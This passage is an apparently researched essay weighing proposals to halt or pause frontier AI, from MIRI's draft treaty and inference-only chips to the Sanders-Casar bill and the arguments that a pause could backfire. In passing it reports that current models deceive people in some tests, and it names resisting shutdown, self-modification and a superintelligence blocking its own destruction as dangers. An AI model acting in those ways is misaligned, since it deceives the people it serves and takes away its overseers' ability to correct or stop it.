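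MIRI wants governments to start by building an off switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop frontier AI on demand. One reason is that this could take years, so governments that waited until they wanted a halt would be unable to carry one out. Another is that people can support an off switch without agreeing that a halt is necessary, since the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and other misuse.

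A disaster might persuade governments to use the switch, first for a short pause and then for a lasting moratorium. MIRI cautions that a catastrophe might come with no earlier disaster to serve as a warning. Events in 2026 suggest that even a warning may not be enough. OpenAI itself called the July attack on Hugging Face a warning shot, but the American response that autumn was a voluntary accord.

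Waiting could also make an off switch harder to build. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that new chips would be much harder to track if production spread more widely. It rates several other changes as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of AI models that can operate on their own. This is a good argument for starting early, whether or not governments ever order a halt.

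### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Other powerful states could join, and a technical body would coordinate the rules and inspections. They describe their text as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses.

The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test whether a system met that definition, so the agreement limits training instead. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

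| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring; may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

Unauthorised development that breaks these limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. People could keep using existing models, and safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

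To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The threshold of 16 makes sense given how long training would take on so few chips. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so at full speed they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. In practice chips run well below full speed, so both would take longer. A developer could break the main limit faster by secretly linking several small groups of chips, so inspectors would have to look for that too.

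Governments can track new chips from the few factories that make them, but chips already sold are much harder to find. To find them, the agreement would have intelligence and police agencies combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity-use data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually replace many of these visits.

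### Why the agreement also limits research

Limits on chips become weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁴ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

To hold capabilities at the same level, governments would have to lower the prohibited threshold almost to where monitoring now begins. They would also have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run too small to police. A single discovery could bring that point closer without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's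 language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

The agreement would therefore prohibit research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. If inspectors found an unknown technique in a medium-sized training run, they would have evidence of prohibited research.

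This is probably the hardest part to verify, because a researcher with a new idea may need little more than a laptop until it is time to test it, whereas a data centre uses a great deal of electricity. It would also restrict freedom much more than counting chips does. But the calculation above shows why a limit on computing alone could not last for decades unless progress in methods slowed sharply.

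Leaving today's models in use creates a similar problem. Scher and colleagues recognise that once AI can substantially automate AI research, existing models could discover the more efficient methods that the agreement forbids people to look for. Governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists this ability among those governments may need. OpenAI's claims about how much of its research is already done by agents suggest that governments may need it soon. Controls on use would be considerably more intrusive than controls on training, because far more people run models than train them.

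### When a country breaks the rules or refuses to join

If a country broke the rules, members of the agreement would first respond with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work on superintelligence by other means. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. A process for settling disputes is meant to keep members from using force unnecessarily.

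Scher and colleagues model parts of their text on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. It probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. Four exceptions in over fifty years may be a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but a single exception would mean failure for a ban on superintelligence, on MIRI's premises.

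The agreement could not last without both the United States and China. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Together they could put great pressure on a smaller country that refused to join. A refusal by a nuclear power would be far more dangerous, because sabotaging its data centres could start the kind of war that Barnett and Scher fear if countries sabotage each other.

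The agreement is meant to end when AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Suggested conditions include years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power.

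These conditions raise a problem for MIRI similar to the one it finds in its opponents' plans. If nobody can test a method on superintelligence before the one attempt that matters, success with weaker systems can't prove that the method will work. A halt would give researchers time to understand AI much better, which should make their judgement more reliable. But somebody would still have to decide that the remaining risk was small enough, and the draft doesn't say how small that is.

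Scher and colleagues said in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, though the political will did not exist. They propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding the stricter rules as support grows.

### A pause built into the chips

Under MIRI's agreement, many chips that can train new models would continue to exist, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them for training. A country that threw out the inspectors could begin training soon afterwards. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired" pause that would gradually remove those chips. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday.

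The proposal relies on a difference between training a model and running it. Running a model, called inference, means passing a question through fixed weights to produce an answer. Training also requires the chip to calculate and apply changes to the weights. An inference-only chip restricts operations that training needs and performs the others efficiently. Designers could also make it run only models that have passed safety tests.

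In the strictest design, manufacturers build one approved model's structure and weights into the chip's circuits. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group, says that such chips already exist but are not very attractive, because newer models soon replace the one they contain. A pause would remove that disadvantage.

Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would register the old chips and check that nobody was using them for training, then phase them out as the new ones became available. The pause would last about ten years. Companies could still sell access to existing models, and internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training chips for research.

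Governments would enforce a halt through the AI chip supply chain, which depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the advanced memory that those chips need, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*. China's largest chip maker, SMIC, has produced AI chips with older machines, but many of them are defective. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also describes this concentration and notes that most of these companies are in countries traditionally allied with the United States.

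Fithian argues that existing chips would be easier to find than one might expect, because a company that buys $10 million of computer equipment reports it to the tax authorities to get the deduction. Cheating would also have to be on an enormous scale to matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A government that wanted to go beyond the frontier would have to hide what that many chips were doing for months or years. Fithian also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If that is right, the United States is better placed to cheat, and inspections would have to satisfy the Chinese government at least as much as the American one.

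The group's members admit several weaknesses. They study only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other has paused. Fithian says the tools for confirming a pause will probably take some time to become reliable. It may be impossible to detect a single computer training a small model. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, though he expects a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could change it quickly.

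The ten-year figure also depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI's researchers cite, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips to test ideas on. Anyone evading the pause would also have trouble getting the right chips at all. Still, the calculation suggests that a pause of this length would need either some control over research or a good deal of luck.

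If China refused, the United States could pause alone for a while to try to persuade it to join. If either country openly continued, Fithian expects that others could slow it down a lot by withholding equipment, but he considers imposing a pause on a superpower much harder than agreeing on one. The supply chain therefore gives governments more power to enforce a deal than to compel a country to join one.

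### From public concern to a treaty

PauseAI, a campaign organisation, has a plan for creating the political will that the other proposals lack. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Volunteers inform the public, protest, and write to and meet politicians. Growing concern is supposed to make politicians feel responsible for the problem. A small group of countries would then start negotiations, perhaps at a summit, and others would join the resulting treaty.

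The group points to the treaties banning blinding laser weapons and ozone-damaging CFCs. These treaties show that countries can give up a technology together. But neither technology offered anything like the economic and military power that governments expect from AI.

PauseAI recognises this difficulty. In explaining why no pause exists yet, it says that politicians who understood the danger might still refuse to slow development because their countries stand to gain so much. It later says the core problem is that politicians lack information and emotional understanding. If the incentives are as strong as PauseAI first suggests, better-informed politicians might still race. Information would help most if it convinced each government that winning the race would be dangerous for the winner too, and that its rivals had come to believe this.

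PauseAI also proposes a way to get a pause that needs far fewer countries. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines TSMC uses, so PauseAI argues that the entire industry would pause if any one of the three did. Campaigners could lobby these companies or the governments with influence over them. Because ASML is based in the Netherlands, the Dutch government could have more influence than the country's size suggests.

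The claim is too strong. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, growth in computing power would slow, perhaps severely after a few years, but TSMC could keep using the machines it had, and OpenAI could keep training models on chips it had already bought. A small country that acted alone would also face intense pressure from the United States and China to reverse the decision. Threatening to stop sales might do more to bring both governments to the negotiating table than actually stopping them.

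### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar propose to begin in the United States without waiting for a treaty. Press reports give conflicting definitions and dates because their bill has had at least two public versions. A release from Sanders's office on 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as "forthcoming". An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses the lower threshold, matching human performance. The version the sponsors unveiled on 23 September uses the higher threshold, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also ban AI able to disempower humanity.

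The temporary pause has a more measurable boundary. It would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft, according to Stan's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

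The president would oversee the department, and so could greatly influence how long the pause lasted. A president who opposed the law could end the pause early by appointing officials to write weak rules quickly, while one who wanted a longer pause could take years to fill the posts. The sponsors could reduce this problem by writing minimum requirements for the rules into the law.

The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call describes this as a ban, while Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because current models already deceive people in some tests, so a literal ban on systems capable of deception could reach models that millions of people use. Casar says the bill targets recursive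 self-improvement and would not pause all AI. Sanders's press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, quotes him as saying the bill would immediately halt the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of people. That goes much further than the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed.

The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. On MIRI's premises, a superintelligence could prevent people from destroying it, so the law would have to work before anyone built one. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which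 presumably means the government would dissolve them.

Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump told the United Nations that week that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Some groups that share the sponsors' fears have also withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the two sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

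The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they won both houses of Congress in November. Democrats made large gains, but the bill faces the same veto threat as milder rules. If it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will also lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. It therefore looks very unlikely to become law before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or a disaster changes many Republican votes.

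Only Congress and the president would have to agree to this law, and American officials could check compliance inside American companies, but it would not bind anyone abroad. The bill tells the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors would use export controls against countries that continued. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause before other countries have agreed to one. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies so closely. An American pause would take away much of what they follow, so they might need more than six months to catch up, but they would probably do so during a pause of several years.

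## Would a halt make matters worse?

Some people who fear advanced AI oppose a halt because they expect it to increase the danger. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this case in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, part of an online debate. The writer Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023), reports that everyone in it thought AI was dangerous but nobody would defend a six-month pause, even though many of them had signed the open letter asking for one.

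David Manheim, who argued for restrictions in that debate, concluded that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values. Some of those predictions look different in 2026. Supporters of a halt have also moved from proposing a short voluntary pause to proposing measures that would bind every developer and control chips. These measures avoid some of the objections raised in 2023 but make others more serious.

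### If only careful developers stop

The companies that worry most about safety are the most likely to join a voluntary pause. They then fall behind, and less careful companies build the most capable models instead. Belrose expected a national ban to have a similar effect, because developers could run illegal projects on computers in other countries and the least cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign companies.

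A law can do much to solve this problem within one country. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, notes that governments already outlaw some research on biological and chemical weapons. He thinks a government that made a serious effort could deter most illegal AI development within its borders.

Without a law, a careful company has to decide whether to stop alone. Alexander returned to this question in the autumn of 2026 with an essay against what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that careful companies and countries should stop even if they expect competitors to carry on. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a global pause but doubts it will happen, so he wants careful companies to be in a good position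 if it doesn't. They would build powerful AI early, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before a less careful competitor could overtake them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this fallback plan is hardly different from racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with openly nationalistic calls for American dominance in AI. Both rest on the belief that "we" are the good side and must therefore build dangerous AI first.

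Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a way for one company to pause alone without permanently giving up frontier development. The company would announce that it had stopped frontier training, move its staff to alignment research and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving also doubts that a promise to stop only if others do would be easier for companies, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

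A conditional pause limits what a careful company can lose, but it may not persuade any other company to pause. Google kept releasing new models after OpenAI's partial pause in September. That is only weak evidence against Irving's plan, because OpenAI had tied its pause to its own safeguards and had not asked Google to match it.

### Would China catch up?

The same problem arises between countries, where no government can impose a law on both sides. How much a country can slow down alone without being overtaken depends on its lead. Alexander's 2023 survey describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and restarts just before its rival catches up. A country two years ahead could stop for almost two years.

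The American lead looks much shorter than that. ChinaTalk estimates it at six or seven months, so a three-month pause would leave three or four, even if having less American work to copy didn't slow Chinese developers. The lead is "nowhere near" long enough for the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, is less worried about China than Amodei is and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if Chinese developers would have to push the frontier forward themselves after catching up. These estimates suggest that the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead, but they are strong evidence against a pause lasting years.

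A large advantage in chips also shrinks over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 3.3 halvings to catch up, which would take a little over two years if the leader had stopped. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The likely range is 5 to 14 months per halving, so the developer with a tenth of the compute might need anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, though AI agents could speed up that progress.

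The United States would need China's agreement for a longer pause. The first reactions in September 2026 were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook". *The Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the plan's backers of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI. Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

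Amodei had given China some reason to be suspicious of pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models. Such measures could extend the American lead, making it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also make it easier for Chinese officials to present pacing as a plan to hold their country back.

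Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the United States and China nevertheless agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. Reuters reported that China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident hotline. The agreement shows that both governments see some common danger, but neither promised to limit development, so it is only slight evidence that they would accept a pause.

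### Does each country gain by racing?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. To see what follows, suppose your government values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 50, a shared future at 75 and extinction at 0. (These values are invented.) If the rival holds back, the expected values are:

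- holding back too: 0.9 × 75 = 67.5
- rushing: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Your government would therefore hold back. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 50 = 20, so your government would rush as well. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each government expects of the other. A government that insists its rival will never cooperate may therefore help cause the rival to rush.

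In the same example, if your government put the risk of rushing alone below 32.5 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, it would rush even if it were sure the rival would hold back. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger may race anyway. Trump's response suggests that this is an obstacle in Washington as well as Beijing.

Lifland's plan to pause and then negotiate is partly meant to convince China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The plan would use up some of the American lead, but it would test whether China would cooperate, which neither side can learn from speeches.

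### A jump at the end of a pause

An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as chips or better algorithms, that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. In 2023 Alexander expected that a simple pause would slow progress in algorithms only slightly and in chips not at all, and that companies would make one large jump as soon as it ended. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and correct problems in simpler systems before they build more powerful ones.

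Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grew fivefold a year during a two-year pause. A company could then start a run 5 × 5 = 25 times as large as any before it. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, that run would achieve as much as one that used the old methods and 225 times as much compute as any run before the pause.

Without the pause, however, companies would have built a model of the same size by the same date. In this example, the pause removes the models in between, from which people might have learned something, but doesn't make the final model more powerful.

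Governments can prevent much of the jump by limiting the supply of chips or by restarting gradually. The table leaves out improvements in methods and compares each run with the largest one before the pause.

| Rule | Largest run when the pause ends | Largest run two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips accumulate and no limit follows | 25 times | 625 times |
| Available compute grows only 1.5-fold a year during the pause, then normally | 2.25 times | 56 times |
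| Available compute stays fixed during the pause, then grows normally | Same size | 25 times |
| Chips accumulate, but a cap on training runs starts at the old size and rises fivefold a year | Same size | 25 times |

The gradual restart avoids the jump even though the chips exist, and it keeps training two years behind where it would have been. Governments could also let developers catch up slowly. If the cap rose tenfold a year, it would reach the available compute in just over four and a half years.

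A gradual restart is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because companies would own hardware they were not allowed to use fully. Belrose expected countries outside a pause to start catching up, and political pressure would then make it hard to lift the restrictions slowly. These problems are a good reason to prefer limits on chip production, such as those in the "hardwired" pause, which would replace training chips with chips that can only run models. Neither approach would stop methods from improving, so some overhang would remain.

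A pause could also lead to a slump in AI development rather than a jump. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rising investment has driven recent progress and that a pause would scare investors away, starting an AI "winter", a long period of low funding. If that happened, companies would buy fewer chips, so the more investment fell, the smaller any jump would be when the pause ended.

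### Safety research without newer models

Belrose thought a pause would also hold back alignment research. She argued that before capable models existed, researchers relied on theory, and some of their ideas led to dead ends. Others replied that the early theory had been partly right. Belrose also feared that officials would have to approve safety research in case it made models more capable, and that this would slow the research as drug regulators slow medical research.

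Her first point was stronger in 2023. Models then were not capable of significant deception or cheating, as Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, so a pause now would leave researchers with plenty to study, at least for a few years. Eventually they might need more advanced systems, since some failures will appear only in those.

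A surgical pause, timed for just before AI becomes dangerous, would give safety researchers the best models that are still safe to study, but nobody knows how to recognise that moment. Alexander reported that supporters of the idea wanted to be very conservative about the timing. Waiting has since become riskier because AI now does more of the work of building its successors, which could shorten the time between a warning sign and a dangerous system.

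The best timing and length for a halt also depend on who will solve alignment. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the research. They could work quickly, but governments would have to let researchers run capable models on many chips, which makes a halt harder to police. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to make people more intelligent first, so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them and the enhanced people would then need time to do the research.

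Another possibility is to copy human brains in software. AI might speed this up, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Someone who is counting on AI researchers can therefore support a pause of a few years with generous access to models, while anyone counting on enhanced humans probably needs a much longer halt.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei often discusses delay in terms of medicine. His father died of hepatitis C when about 40 percent of patients could be cured. A few years later, a new drug raised the figure to 95 percent. Amodei mentioned this in a CBS interview in September, which 龙玥 covered in Chinese in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. If AI would bring similar advances, people would die during a pause who would otherwise have lived.

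Carlsmith estimates how much a pause would have to reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as one caused by nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

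The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less willing to wait. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, he considers only people alive today and puts their average yearly risk of death at 2.5 percent, because they have about 40 years left. He concludes that they would benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most. On the simplest version of this reasoning, a one-year pause that cut the risk from AI from 20 percent to 18 percent would be justified at Carlsmith's death rate but not at Bostrom's.

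These calculations are a problem for some advocates of a halt. If the total risk from AI were only 1 percent, a pause could remove at most 1 percentage point. That would justify about 16 months of delay for the sake of people now alive (1 ÷ 0.75 years), or ten years if only humanity's long-term survival counted (1 ÷ 0.1). And if safety research stopped making progress, further delay would bring no benefit, even if the risk were still high. A rule that halted AI until experts were virtually certain it was safe could therefore do harm by lasting too long.

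A pause might also never end. Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate (not the MIRI researcher of the same surname), pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent and to the decades when regulation nearly stopped the construction of new nuclear plants. Alexander took the danger of a permanent pause seriously. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI, the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century was better than even. He still supported short, carefully planned pauses.

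Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a permanent stop unlikely. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will have every reason to return to it, and she sees no need for the present generation to take a huge risk on their behalf. A useful technology can stall for decades, as nuclear power did. But a country that gives up nuclear power can use other sources of energy, while governments have no substitute for what they expect from superintelligence. The greater danger with a long halt is probably that someone will break it, rather than that it will become permanent.

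### The power needed for enforcement

Belrose opposed a global halt even if governments could make it work, because she thought it would require something close to a world government. She put the chance of tyranny in that case at roughly 30 to 40 percent, and the risk of extinction from failed alignment at only 1 or 2 percent. Anyone who accepts those figures should reject a global halt, but most people who want one think the alignment risk is far higher.

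Alexander called the fear of a world dictatorship "silly". He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that the public would turn against a ban that interfered with ordinary computers. This argument is reassuring about tyranny only if enforcement is weak, and a halt lasting decades would need enforcement strong enough to control research and small groups of chips.

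Carlsmith worries most about what happens when governments want to allow a new system. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI without developing any, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. Rival countries have no neutral regulator to do this. International inspectors would need to study the methods behind an American model, and the US government would fear that some inspectors were passing secrets to China.

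The governments could share their methods openly, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could refuse to approve anything, but that would turn a pause into an indefinite halt. Or they could combine their work in one international project or let one powerful country enforce the rules, but whoever was in charge would gain enormous power. Checking for secret research makes the problem worse. Carlsmith thinks that being confident nobody anywhere was improving AI methods would require surveillance much more frightening than tracking chips.

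Continued development can also concentrate power, in a company or government that gets far ahead of everyone else. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He doesn't claim to know whether restraint would make power more or less concentrated overall. A short pause based on counting chips seems much less dangerous in this respect than a permanent regime that also polices ideas.

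### Infeasible, undesirable or both?

Amodei's statement that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" combines a prediction with a value judgement. The prediction is well supported for the near future, because Trump opposes any slowdown and China is suspicious of American motives. It is weaker in the longer term, because governments can build some of the missing means for a pause. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' request for the US government to help develop pacing tools.

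Amodei gives three reasons for the value judgement, and they apply to different kinds of pause. The first is that authoritarian states might build AI before anyone else, but this would not apply if the pause also bound them. The second is the benefits of AI, which are a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay of a year or two. The third is his belief that companies can build AI safely, which suggests that a pause may be unnecessary. But he also says that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. A universal pause could provide that time, though Amodei could reply that pacing would too, without stopping the benefits or the supply of new models to study.

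His September essay similarly mixes the cases. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first outcome would happen if everyone stopped, and the second if democracies stopped alone.

Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to answer a request he attributes to Scott Alexander, that company leaders say whether they would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. He suspects Amodei would oppose even that, and thinks Amodei should then say that his other objections are enough to reject a pause. In the CBS interview, Amodei rejected the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence because the medical benefits would never arrive. But that ban would be permanent, so his answer doesn't settle what he thinks of a universal pause that could end.

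In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment.

A company leader who agreed to halt if competitors also had to stop would lose little ground in the race, and would give governments a reason to invest in ways of checking compliance. If a leader refused, the public would know that competition with China was not the decisive objection.

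### Restraint alongside technical work

Carlsmith accepts that many of the backfire arguments have force, but he still thinks restraint deserves serious effort. He argues that if there are realistic situations humanity can survive only by slowing AI down, people who reject all restraint are in effect planning to die in those situations. He wants governments to start building the ability to slow AI down now, so that they can use it if the evidence of danger grows.

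He thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, mainly by controlling compute. He is much less confident about decades, because secret improvements in methods would be hard to detect. The first few years would also be the most valuable, since researchers would make the easiest progress then. Political will is the main thing missing, but it could grow quickly as AI changes people's lives. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Allies mobilising 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

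Carlsmith would have governments apply safety standards at each new level of capability, rather than rely on one long pause to solve the problem. They would let development continue when a system met the standards, and adjust the standards if illegal projects were catching up. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no ban could last forever.

This is why Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would give up technical alignment work and campaign only for a ban. If a halt failed or lasted just a few years, people would need to know how to make the next systems safe. Working only for a ban makes sense for someone who is highly confident that humanity cannot survive without a halt of several decades, but he sees no good basis for that confidence. He also asks supporters of restraint to admit its drawbacks. Even if a substantial risk of misalignment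 remained, he could come to oppose a particular restriction if it concentrated too much power or let an authoritarian government gain too much of an advantage.

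## Does despair make a bad outcome likelier?

Critics of the halt camp often accuse it of defeatism, which they say makes disaster more likely. They conflate a high estimate of the danger, the belief that nothing can help, and public messages that frighten people. These often occur separately. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, yet they have drafted a treaty to prevent it. Campaigners can also frighten an audience about a danger they privately consider small.

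Only the belief that nothing can help gives anyone a reason to give up. What an effort is worth depends on the size of the danger and on how much of it the effort could remove:

reduction in risk = risk without the effort × share of that risk the effort removes

Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 percent and thinks a campaign could remove a tenth of it, a cut of 8 percentage points. Another puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks the same campaign could remove half of it, a cut of 2.5 points. The first person is more pessimistic about the risk but has more reason to work on the campaign. Someone who thinks the campaign would remove none of the risk has no reason to work on it, however high they think the risk is.

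### The charge against "doomerism"

Amodei made the best-known version of the accusation in January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks people to avoid "doomerism", which he first defines as believing that doom is inevitable, and he calls this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He doesn't explain how the belief would fulfil itself, but probably researchers who think catastrophe is certain would leave the field, and voters who think so would stop asking for safeguards. Companies would then build AI with fewer safeguards, making catastrophe more likely. This would happen only if enough people gave up and their work would have helped.

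Amodei then widens the definition to include thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He says this led to a backlash, and the issue became polarised and gridlocked.

The backlash would be a different problem from despair, because people who demand extreme action have not given up. Any harm they did would come from pushing too hard, so evidence that alarming campaigns provoke opposition would not show that pessimism is self-fulfilling. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects to the passage for another reason, accusing Amodei of narrowing the range of acceptable proposals and attacking anyone who speaks too plainly.

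### What "Death with Dignity" asked people to do

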